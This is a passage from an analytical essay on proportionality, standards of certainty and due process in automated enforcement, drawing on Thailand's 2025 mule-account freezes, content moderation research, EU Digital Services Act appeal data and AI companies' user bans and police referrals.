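Thailand's 2025 campaign against money mules harmed bystanders on a much larger scale. Scams had cost the Thai public nearly 98 billion baht in one year, according to East & Partners' *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025). Stolen money left the system in three minutes, while victims took more than 18 hours on average to notice the theft. In Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025), Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor at the Bank of Thailand, said that the authorities therefore had to "cast a wide net" to recover victims' money. They traced stolen money from account to account, and banks suspended accounts along the way. The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that about 10,000 accounts were suspended between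 7 and 11 September.

Honest traders lost access to their money partly because scammers had changed their methods. A police cybercrime commissioner said in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025) that criminals were buying goods from unsuspecting vendors with stolen money, then reselling the goods for cash. In another case, scammers sent 100,000 baht to a child's account, pretending it was a mistake, and persuaded the child to forward it. The bank froze the child's account.

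The freezes also affected people whose accounts were not frozen. Some market traders stopped accepting transfers, and people queued at cash machines to withdraw their savings. The Bank of Thailand later confirmed that fear of the freezes had caused unusual cash withdrawals that September, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Payment habits returned to normal by October, so this harm was widespread but brief.

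Nobody has published a reliable count of the innocent account holders. When officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September, they unblocked only 11. The Nation Thailand reports that most of the other accounts had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail, but so does an honest vendor whose customer pays with stolen money. In Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), Daranee instead attributed the low number to limits on verification. The review therefore doesn't show that nine out of ten account holders were guilty. Thairath's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) gives a much larger figure of 3.56 million suspended accounts at the end of March 2026, but this is a running total of suspected mule accounts, not a count of people wrongly frozen out.

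The benefits are also uncertain. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) reports that Thai authorities closed the accounts between October 2025 and June 2026. According to government figures in the article, the wider crackdown helped 862 victims and prevented losses of more than 82 million baht, or about $2.45 million. That is about $7 for each closed account. If one in ten of those accounts belonged to an innocent person, an average loss of about $70 each would cancel out the savings. The official figure probably understates the benefit, though, because it is unlikely to include scams that criminals gave up for lack of accounts. The authorities also froze assets worth 3.6 billion baht.

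Recovering money for victims is not always a net benefit. Suppose a scammer steals 100,000 baht and spends it on refrigerators from an honest shop. If the bank takes the money from the shop and returns it to the victim, the loss moves from one innocent party to another, because the shop has already handed over the refrigerators. Recovering the same sum from a mule's account prevents a loss, because the mule was not entitled to the money. The bank may not know which case it has. That uncertainty supports a short hold while the bank finds out, but it does not support keeping the shop's money.

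The war model would not permit the bank to keep money it knows belongs to an honest vendor either. The law of war allows some harm to civilians as a side effect of attacking a legitimate target, but it forbids using harm to civilians as the means. Taking the vendor's money to repay the victim would use harm to the vendor as the means.

The authorities could reply that the scammers are to blame, since they chose to hide behind honest traders. Armies make the same argument. When Iraqi forces retreated into the city of Nasiriyah in 2003, an American artillery commander held them responsible for any civilians his guns might kill. But under international law, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties. Hurka thinks the moral question is harder, because it makes no difference to the civilians killed who put them in danger, but it also seems wrong for an enemy to gain protection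 by behaving badly. The second concern matters little in the vendor's case, because a bank can still freeze the scammers' own accounts even if his losses are counted in full.

Officials also insisted that banks were suspending only the suspicious amount, for at most seven days, and promised faster releases. Suspending only that amount is better than freezing a whole account, but if it is one large payment, a trader may need it to buy the next day's stock. The Phuket News also reports that the amount to be frozen sometimes exceeded the balance, so the account showed a negative balance.

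### Small losses for many people

Most enforcement mistakes cost the innocent person less than a week's income. Suppose a bank must delay 100,000 legitimate payments by an hour each to stop one thief from emptying a pensioner's account. If an hour's delay counts as 1 unit of harm and the loss of the pensioner's savings counts as 50,000, the delays do twice as much harm as they prevent. Many people would still want the bank to protect the pensioner.

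The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends that reaction with an example. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

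But never adding up smaller losses is hard to accept, because saving one person's life would then always matter more than saving a million people from losing a leg. Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise, in which smaller losses add up only if each is serious enough to compete with the largest loss on the other side. An hour's delay doesn't compete with losing your life savings, but losing a week's trade might, at least for someone who lives on what they sell. On this view, the bank may delay the 100,000 payments, but the Thai authorities had to add up the losses of every trader who couldn't buy stock. One weakness of the compromise is that nobody can say exactly when a loss becomes serious enough to count.

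A bank that records only the average delay per payment will also miss two problems. Among 100,000 payments delayed by an hour, a few may be for urgent medicine or a deposit due that afternoon, and those losses are not small. The same customers may also be delayed repeatedly. A seller whose payments often look unusual might face 200 holds a year, and even on Scanlon's view, the harm to her is the total from all of them.

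Another defence of the bank's policy is that its customers would accept it in advance as a kind of insurance, putting up with occasional delays in return for protection against ruin. This defence works if the same people bear the delays and get the protection. It is weaker if market traders bear most of the delays, mainly for the benefit of savers.

A simple sum may also give the wrong weight to the bank's own part in the harm. Hurka thinks harms that people cause count somewhat more than harms they fail to prevent. A bank causes the harm of a freeze but usually only fails to prevent a theft, so the freeze should need a larger benefit to justify it. The difference is smaller for a bank than for a passer-by, though, because the bank carries out the thief's transfer.

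### A formula for proportionate moderation

An enforcement system can apply these distinctions only if its designers build them in. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) includes proportionality in an algorithm that regulates a whole platform much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. At each step, the algorithm compares the platform's total harmfulness, activity and engagement with target levels, then chooses a measure for each post. It tries to minimise a loss that combines the squared deviations from the targets with a penalty for disproportionate measures.

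Each post has a severity score from 0 to 1, and each measure counts as proportionate for a range of scores. The penalty is zero inside that range and the square of the distance to the nearest edge outside it. The penalties for a post that scores 0.5 are as follows.

| Measure | Proportionate range | Penalty for a post scoring 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.0–0.2 | 0.09 |
| Warning | 0.2–0.4 | 0.01 |
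| Demotion | 0.4–0.6 | 0 |
| Removal | 0.6–0.8 | 0.01 |
| Ban | 0.8–1.0 | 0.09 |

The researchers simulated 10,000 users over 100 time steps. With no moderation, the total loss was 0.621. Removing every post that scored above 0.7 raised the loss slightly, to 0.677, because it reduced activity and engagement so much. Always matching the measure to a post's severity lowered it to 0.315. The two algorithms that also took account of the whole platform lowered it to 0.080 and 0.065. One never banned anyone under ordinary conditions, and the other did so only briefly at the start.

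These results suggest that a platform can reduce harmful content with mostly mild measures. The formula also captures an important part of narrow proportionality, because it discourages severe penalties for minor violations, but it differs from the moral idea in several ways.

The penalties are symmetrical, so ignoring a post that scores 0.5 counts as just as disproportionate as banning its author for life. But moral proportionality sets only an upper limit on harm. A platform that does too little may fail the victims, but it does not harm the author disproportionately. Matching a penalty to the severity of a violation is also closer to punishment than to defence.

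The algorithm can also exceed the upper limit when doing so helps the platform enough, because Tessa and colleagues deliberately made proportionality a cost to weigh against other goals rather than a fixed rule. Those goals include activity and engagement, which partly represent the platform's economic interests and partly represent what users gain from the platform. Hurka's account would not let the economic interests justify extra harm to a user, but the formula doesn't separate them from users' gains.

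During a simulated surge of harmful posts, the algorithm with the lowest loss shifted towards harsher measures for the more severe posts. A user could therefore receive a heavier penalty because other people were behaving badly. This may be reasonable if a threat is more dangerous during a riot than on a quiet day. It is harder to justify if the post is no more dangerous than before and the platform only wants to bring its totals back to target.

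Harm to bystanders enters the formula only through those totals. If a platform bans the owner of a dress shop, the algorithm counts the drop in posts and engagement, but not her lost income or her customers' lost contact with her. If other users then post more, the totals recover even though she is no better off. The simulation also treats each post's score as its true severity, so it leaves out cases where an innocent post is mistaken for a harmful one. To cover wide proportionality, the designers would need to add a separate penalty term for harm to innocent people, including those the system flags by mistake. They would also need to make the upper limit on harm to the target absolute, so that gains elsewhere on the platform could not justify exceeding it.

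## How sure a system must be before it acts

Unlike the scores in Tessa and colleagues' simulation, a real system's scores are sometimes wrong, so its designers have to decide how likely guilt must be before the software acts. Courts and armies have their own standards for this but seldom express them as numbers.

### Standards of certainty in policing and war

In American law, the certainty an officer needs depends on what the officer is about to do. A brief street stop requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts, not just a hunch, that point to a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to think the suspect may well have committed a crime. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting percentages on these standards, but probable cause can fall short of 50%, and judges asked about the criminal standard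 often say about 90%.

The lower standards are tolerable because more checks come later. An officer who arrests the wrong person may put them in a cell for a night, but a court can still let them go. A bank that permanently closes an account because of one score punishes the customer on suspicion alone, without any further check.

No trial follows an air strike, so the law of war requires the commander to make a reasonable judgment from the information available at the time. If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the commander must presume that they are. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption. When Britain ratified the 1977 protocol that contains the rule, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Even on that reading, a commander needs good grounds for treating someone as an enemy, so the war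 model doesn't simply accept weaker evidence than policing does.

Commanders have always had to act without certainty. Chapa points out that a bomb's precision is usually measured by the radius of a circle in which only half the bombs land. For American bombers in the Second World War, that radius was roughly 1,200 feet. He distinguishes between whether an attack was proportionate on the commander's evidence and whether it was proportionate given what happened. The first matters for blame, and the second for who suffered unjustly. He argues that armies have a duty to bring the two closer together by improving their software and teaching commanders how it fails.

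Banks have less excuse than armies for failing to check how often their judgments are right. A commander may fight a battle unlike any before it, while a bank scores millions of similar payments and can review the results.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. That gives 900 correct flags and 9,990 mistaken ones, so only about 8% of flags are right, even though the bank could truthfully advertise that its system clears 99% of honest payments.

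This happens because honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the frauds do. In the next table, the 900 correct flags stay the same and only the false-positive rate changes.

| Honest payments wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
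| 0.005% | 900 | 50 | 95% |

Very roughly, 8% might justify a question, 47% is near probable cause, and 95% would satisfy a criminal court. Getting from the first row to the last requires a 200-fold improvement in the software. A bank could also cut false positives just by raising its threshold, but it would then catch fewer than 900 frauds.

The same software's flags are right much more often where fraud is common. If 1 payment in 100 were fraudulent, it would make 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 mistaken ones, so 48% of its flags would be right. A vendor that tests its product on a sample full of fraud will therefore get a better result than a bank that runs the product on everybody.

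A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If the bank runs the 10,890 flagged payments through another test with the same error rates, 810 frauds and about 100 honest payments remain flagged, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Another model trained on the same records may repeat the first test's mistakes, but checking the customer's invoice or calling the sender will often catch them.

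### A threshold for action

How certain the bank needs to be depends on what it stands to prevent and whom it might hurt. Let p be the chance that the account holder is guilty. If he is guilty, acting averts harm b but also does him harm h. His harm counts at a weight w, between 0 and 1, so the gain is b − wh. If he is innocent, acting averts nothing and does him harm c, which counts in full. The bank should act only if the expected gain is larger than the expected harm:

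p(b − wh) > (1 − p)c

Provided that b is greater than wh, this is the same as requiring

p > c / (b − wh + c)

For closing an account, illustrative values are b = 10, h = 6 and c = 6. Under the war model, the guilty man's losses have no weight, so w = 0 and the threshold is 6/16, or 0.375. If they have half weight under the policing model, w = 0.5 and the threshold is 6/13, or about 0.46.

The same formula applies to the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to the figure judges give for the criminal standard.

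In the payments example, flags that are right 8% of the time fall far short of the required certainty under both models, while flags that are right 47% of the time just meet it. On these numbers, the quality of the software matters more than the choice of model. But the formula so far compares closing the account only with doing nothing, and the bank has other options.

Suppose a one-day hold would avert 9 units of harm if the account holder is guilty, and do 0.5 units of harm to the account holder, guilty or not. The threshold for a hold is about 5% under either model, so even a flag with an 8% chance of guilt justifies one. Closure must be justified by what it adds to the hold, which is 1 more unit averted for 5.5 more units of harm to the account holder. If harm to the guilty has no weight (w = 0), the bank would need to be about 85% sure of guilt to close the account. If it has half weight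 (w = 0.5), the extra harm to a guilty account holder counts as 2.75 units, more than the 1 unit gained, so closure isn't justified even when guilt is certain. If the bank also adopts the soldier's presumption that force against a target is necessary, it skips this comparison and closes accounts when it is 37.5% sure of guilt.

An operator makes a worse mistake if it treats all flagged people as enemies, because it has then in effect set c to zero as well as w. The threshold falls to zero, so any suspicion is enough for the system to act.

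Some philosophers of war also favour weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Robert Underwood, an American army officer who fought in Iraq, applies this approach to killing under uncertainty in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (2019). Like McMahan, he thinks that unavoidable harm should fall on whoever is most responsible for the situation. He accepts that this can make someone only slightly responsible liable to a very large harm, if every other way of distributing it is worse. A bank might reason similarly that a payee who is quite possibly a money mule should bear a loss before a pensioner who certainly did nothing. But the bank seldom has to choose between them, since it can hold the money while it investigates, or bear the loss itself.

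A high probability may also be the wrong kind of evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. If the organisers sue a spectator picked at random, there is a 50.1% chance that he got in without paying, which is technically enough to win a civil case. Most people think he shouldn't lose, because the evidence would be the same if he had bought a ticket. Similarly, if 60% of the accounts opened at one branch last spring turned out to belong to mules, every account in that group would pass both thresholds for closure, including one that a student opened to receive her wages. The bank would have good reason to look more closely at her account, as it would at one linked to a fraudster's by a shared laptop, but not to close it.

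### Choosing which errors to make

Companies often reply that mistakes are inevitable. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek turns that excuse into a serious argument about how to run a platform.

1. Volume makes error certain. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, without counting spam and fake accounts. If only 1% of those decisions were wrong, that would be 11,000 mistakes a day.
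2. More staff and better tools reduce the number but can't bring it to zero. Matching software makes mistakes like the journalist's suspension, and it also misses altered copies, such as the 800 or more variants of the Christchurch massacre video that people uploaded to Facebook. Software that predicts violations makes other mistakes.
3. At any given level of technical performance, missing fewer violations usually means flagging more innocent posts.
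4. Designers therefore settle the balance between the two kinds of error before anyone writes the posts, whether they admit it or not. They should choose it deliberately and say what they chose.

Douek notes that the law does this too. Burdens of proof determine who bears the risk of a wrong verdict, and American free speech doctrine tolerates much harmful speech to avoid punishing protected speech. She thinks splitting up the big platforms wouldn't help, because people would post just as much elsewhere. Her later paper, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), adds that correcting mistakes one at a time is not enough, and that regulators should look at the design decisions behind them.

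This is a convincing answer to anyone who demands zero errors, but the fact that some errors are inevitable doesn't make any particular number of them acceptable. People who start from individual rights can reply that the bank knows before it switches the software on that it will flag 9,990 honest payments, even though it doesn't know whose. It can't justify this to those customers merely by telling them that the software does more good than harm overall. On a view like Scanlon's, the bank needs a justification that each of them could accept, including those who lose most.

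The reply doesn't require perfection either. Most of us accept criminal courts even though we know they convict some innocent people, because we would be worse off without them and because they take considerable trouble to avoid mistakes. A bank could defend a one-day hold in much the same way. It would find it much harder to justify permanently closing an honest trader's account to her, particularly if a phone call would have cleared her.

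Whether people would accept a system's error rate depends partly on when they are asked. Before the system runs, a 1% risk of a mistaken flag on each payment sounds easy to accept. But over 100 payments, a customer has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken flag if the mistakes fall at random. Usually they fall more heavily on some people than on others. Douek cites research on biases in software that judges language, and someone whose dialect the software often misreads faces a higher risk than her neighbours for the same protection. She can reasonably reject a policy that they accept. A bank or platform therefore needs to know its false-positive rate for different groups, because a low average can hide a rate that nobody in one of those groups would agree to.

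Douek could accept most of this, since she already wants much stronger safeguards for removing an account than for labeling posts about 5G. The rights-based view adds that, past a certain severity, the operator can't make up for a mistake by pointing to the number of violations it caught.

### When certainty was too low

In 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that it wrongly accused people in over 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, who had two young children, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

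Michigan later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. That left about 7% that were right, close to the 8% in the payments example. The main evidence was often a mismatch between a claimant's records and an employer's. Such a mismatch is a good reason to ask a question, but evidence that weak would barely justify a police stop in the street, and Michigan treated it as grounds for penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits.

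Raji and colleagues point out that debates about automated systems usually assume that the system works and then weigh its benefits against its harms. If it doesn't work, it has no benefits to weigh, and the operator should stop using it. This also bears on Douek's argument, because before anyone chooses which errors to make, they should check that the tool works well enough to give them a real choice.

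The best public evidence on today's platforms comes from appeals. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the largest platforms' reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed themselves in 39.1% of them. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* gives a similar figure for EU users of Tumblr, which the company owns. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a far lower figure for people banned from its AI services.

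| Second half of 2025 | Appeals or disputes | Share the user or complainant won |
|---|---|---|
| Largest platforms, internal complaints (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Independent dispute bodies (Maynard) | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Tumblr users in the EU (Automattic) | 8,288 | 42% |
| Banned Anthropic accounts (Anthropic) | about 52,000 | about 3% |

None of these figures is an error rate. People who think they are innocent are more likely to appeal, which pushes the figures up. Some EU complaints also come from people who reported a post that the platform left online, so some reversals correct missed violations rather than false positives. The rates also vary between companies, from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. Google Search disclosed no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

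Counting only proven mistakes creates the opposite distortion, because most people never complain. The 17.7 million reversals are about 0.5% of the 3.8 billion decisions in the EU register's latest six-month count. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 0.1%. Its bans may be very accurate, or most people who lose an account may just open another one somewhere else. Appeals can't show which explanation is right, but an inexpensive random check could. If independent reviewers looked at 1,000 randomly chosen suspensions, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points.

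The 85.5% figure probably overstates the platforms' mistakes. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* looks at how these independent bodies decide disputes. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, decided over 7,000 disputes by default because it couldn't review the content. In the roughly 3,000 where it could, it sided with users 59% of the time. Another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases.

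Those independent reviewers know least about account suspensions. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of these disputes platforms can't or won't hand over the content a reviewer would need. A platform that can't produce the evidence for a suspension can hardly show that it met any standard of certainty.

### Banning users and telling the police

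AI companies face a version of the same problem when someone tells a chatbot about a violent plan. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states its threshold for acting as a number. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation and trained staff then read it in context. If they find a "bannable offense", the company aims to cut the user off immediately, but it tells the police only when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

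OpenAI has loosened the second standard. It had said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In June 2025 it banned a Canadian user whose account its software had flagged, but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

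Ann O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company did not report the account because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see. She wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months earlier. The criteria are now more flexible, so a user need not mention a target, a method and a time, and the company would report the same account today. Some of the employees who reviewed the account had wanted to contact the police at the time, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case. OpenAI has said that reporting people too readily could distress a young person when officers turn up unannounced.

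In Chapa's terms, keeping quiet was plainly wrong given what happened. Whether it was also wrong given the evidence depends on what the reviewers read and how many similar conversations came to nothing. Those conversations are easy to forget after a massacre. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack, and its software flags 90% of them and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 450 people planning an attack and about 50,000 other people, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right.

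If stopping an attack is worth 10,000 units and an unnecessary police visit does 50 units of harm, the threshold is about 0.5%, and the company should report all 50,450 people. But police with that many reports would struggle to find the 450 that mattered, so b would be much smaller than 10,000. A report may also lead to more than a visit. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. After OpenAI passed on information about him, he spent 54 days in custody, and he is barred from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversations. If an innocent person could go through that, c might be 2,000 instead of 50, and the threshold would rise to about 17%.

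Human review is therefore essential, because nearly all flags are wrong and reviewers can pick out the ones worth an officer's time. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals between July and September 2026 suggest that it filters heavily. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists far more child-safety reports, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, all to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. This is partly because an abuse image is itself the offence and software can often match it to a known file, whereas a violent conversation is only weak evidence of what someone may do later.

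A ban needs a separate justification, because it may prevent very little. The Tumbler Ridge suspect had a second ChatGPT account, which O'Leary says the company discovered only after police released the suspect's name. A ban can even make things worse if the company can no longer see what a dangerous user is planning. A ban makes most sense when the chatbot's help is itself the danger, such as when someone wants instructions for a weapon.

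Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. The Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling its chatbot Claude about her violent ideas, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals in six weeks and no published threshold for either. American and Canadian laws allow companies to disclose user data in an emergency but don't require it, so companies set their own thresholds, as *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't said whether the report will include how many of its referrals turned out to be unfounded, the figure needed to judge whether its threshold is too low.

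## Warnings, reasons and appeals

An innocent person can often clear up a mistake quickly if somebody tells her what she is suspected of and listens to her answer. The journalist in the post case could point to her commentary, and an honest seller could send the bank an invoice. Police owe suspects several duties that give them a chance to answer. Soldiers owe an enemy far fewer, though the law of war imposes some.

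### Duties before and after force

Police officers must normally identify themselves and give a warning before they fire. Soldiers may ambush an enemy without warning, since an enemy who expects an attack will take cover or shoot first. Soldiers must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them when circumstances permit.

Soldiers also have reason to warn people they cannot identify. Gaggioli records a debate among experts about a car speeding towards an army checkpoint. Like the ICRC, the experts broadly favoured step-by-step escalation in cases of doubt, but they disagreed about its legal basis. Many saw escalation as a way to find out whether the driver was a legitimate target, which the law of war already requires soldiers to check. Others thought that a driver whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so only police rules could permit force. On the first view, a warning is partly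 a way to gather evidence, because most innocent drivers will stop. A bank's question to a payee also gathers evidence if honest sellers are more likely than money mules to produce an invoice.

Much depends on planning. The experts suggested asking local people which signs would make them stop at a checkpoint, because a warning doesn't protect drivers who misread it. On one view, whether an army must give its soldiers milder equipment depends on what the mission's planners could have foreseen, even if the unrest surprises the soldiers on the spot. A platform can certainly foresee that software matching propaganda clips will flag reporters' posts, so it has little excuse for launching it without a way for reporters to appeal.

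The two models differ most in what they require after force is used. Human rights law requires the state to investigate at least any alleged violation of the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights expects an investigation after every violent death. The investigators must be independent, act promptly, collect the available evidence and involve the victim's family. The law of war mainly requires investigations of suspected war crimes and certain deaths in captivity. It does not require one when a soldier lawfully kills an enemy fighter.

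Most of the Geneva experts thought the war rule should take precedence in armed conflict, because armies cannot investigate every death. Some replied that it is often impossible to know whether a killing was lawful until someone has investigated. This reply is stronger for software than for armies, because a platform can easily record the post, the score and the rule behind every suspension, and give them to a reviewer if the user complains.

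An independent reviewer can work for the organization under review. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), a case about killings by British troops in occupied Iraq, the European Court objected that the military's investigators were not operationally independent of the chain of command, but it did not object to the military investigating itself. By that standard, a platform's own staff may hear appeals if they do not answer to the team that set the threshold.

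The planners may also be at fault, rather than the person who fired. In *McCann* (1995), British soldiers had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. The European Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found that the authorities had violated the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation. With enforcement software, the planners are nearly always the right people to question.

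Police must also get medical help for anyone they injure, and UNODC notes that this includes suspects. Similarly, a bank that freezes an account could release enough money for rent and food, even to a probable accomplice. The table restates these duties as requirements for an enforcement system.

| Duty | Police | Soldiers | Enforcement system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | Before firing, unless a warning would be dangerous or pointless | Civilians, where circumstances permit | Notify the person before acting, or at the same time if waiting would let the harm happen |
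| **Give reasons** | Tell people why they are under arrest | None owed to a target | State the rule, the act and the part software played |
| **Review** | Independent investigation | Investigation of suspected war crimes | A human reviewer who sees the evidence and did not set the threshold |
| **Repair** | Medical aid, and compensation for unlawful force | Medical care for the wounded on both sides | Restore the account and its contents, clear the record and pay for losses |
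| **Let people stop** | End force when the need has passed | Accept surrender | Lift the restriction when the conduct ends, or set a date to reconsider it |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

EU law already requires online platforms to do much of what the last column describes. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to enforce their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Most moderation falls under this rule. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal.

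Article 17 requires a platform to give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off its income, or suspends an account. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rule that the statement is due no later than the start of the restriction. Users therefore have a right to notice but not to advance warning. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The text from the Council of the EU requires it to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" so that the user can appeal effectively.

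Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act sets no minimum time for human review, so a reviewer who approves the software's decision after a few seconds might satisfy the wording. Small companies are exempt under Article 19.

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The decision doesn't bind the platform, but users can still go to court.

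Article 23 comes closest to the policing model. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Before suspending someone, they must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of the person's posts, their gravity and, if possible, the person's intent. These safeguards do not cover people who only break a platform's own terms. Platforms base nearly all their decisions on those terms, so most users have only the vaguer protection of Article 14.

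Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years. Far fewer take their disputes to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and took 65 days on average to decide one. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but by the end of March the centre had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of them. It asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension, but some platforms reply that they cannot find it, and others send the user's profile description instead.

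When the centre did see the post, it sided with the suspended user 35% of the time. It agreed with TikTok about a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. It disagreed about a Romanian user accused of hate speech, because the post degraded nobody from a protected group, and TikTok followed that decision. The 35% may understate how often the platforms were wrong, since it covers only the cases in which they produced evidence. The centre also does not take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it cannot help people who face the most serious accusation.

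Winning an appeal often doesn't change what the platform does. An article for DSA Observatory, co-written by staff of the dispute body User Rights, compares the outcomes of the body's cases at different platforms. The final status of the content matched User Rights' view in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, against about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. The cases may differ in kind, but hardly by enough to explain a gap that large.

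The same article reports more encouraging evidence about letting people explain themselves. User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before it rules, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then corrected its own decision, though at one platform the rate was only about 2%. Some platforms may have given in to avoid the trouble of a dispute, but a simple exchange of information still settled these cases.

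Meta's users should soon find it easier to explain their appeals. The European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026). People who appeal will get a text box and may attach up to three files (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). Previously they could not attach a document even to prove that a Facebook page was theirs. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, wants to know who will read the evidence and how much of that work Meta will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its case does not mean it has found Meta compliant with all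 the rules on reporting content.

Compensation is the weakest part of the Act. Article 54 lets users claim for losses that a platform causes by breaching its obligations. A platform that follows every procedure and still bans the wrong person may not have breached any obligation, so that person would have to seek compensation under national law. On McMahan's view, the platform would owe her compensation even without a breach.

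### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

The Oversight Board went into more detail in June 2026, when it upheld the ban over the bullseye posts. The case was a pilot, so the Board offered principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations.

The Board wants platforms to tell users which rule they broke, in a language they understand, and whether automation or a government request played a part. People who lose an account should still be able to see these reasons and appeal in writing, perhaps with the help of labels such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting". The second label would suit the journalist in the post case. The Board also points out that an appeal is useless if the company reruns the same software on the same inputs. It prioritizes human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

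Meta's published rules did not meet this standard. Users could be blocked from creating content for 30 days after five strikes according to one page, but after ten according to another. It was also unclear when Meta would use strikes and when it would ban someone immediately. Colombia's army has a simpler way to keep two sets of rules apart. According to Gaggioli, its soldiers follow a "blue card" in law enforcement and a "red card" in combat, and a battalion commander decides which applies. The cards work badly in a riot where fighters mix with civilians, because they are designed for situations where only one set of rules applies. Meta's system has a similar gap, since a very serious violation with mitigating circumstances fits neither strikes nor an immediate ban.

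In the bullseye case, Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The delay left her in danger, and the Board thought it also meant the account holder missed chances to understand what he had done wrong and change.

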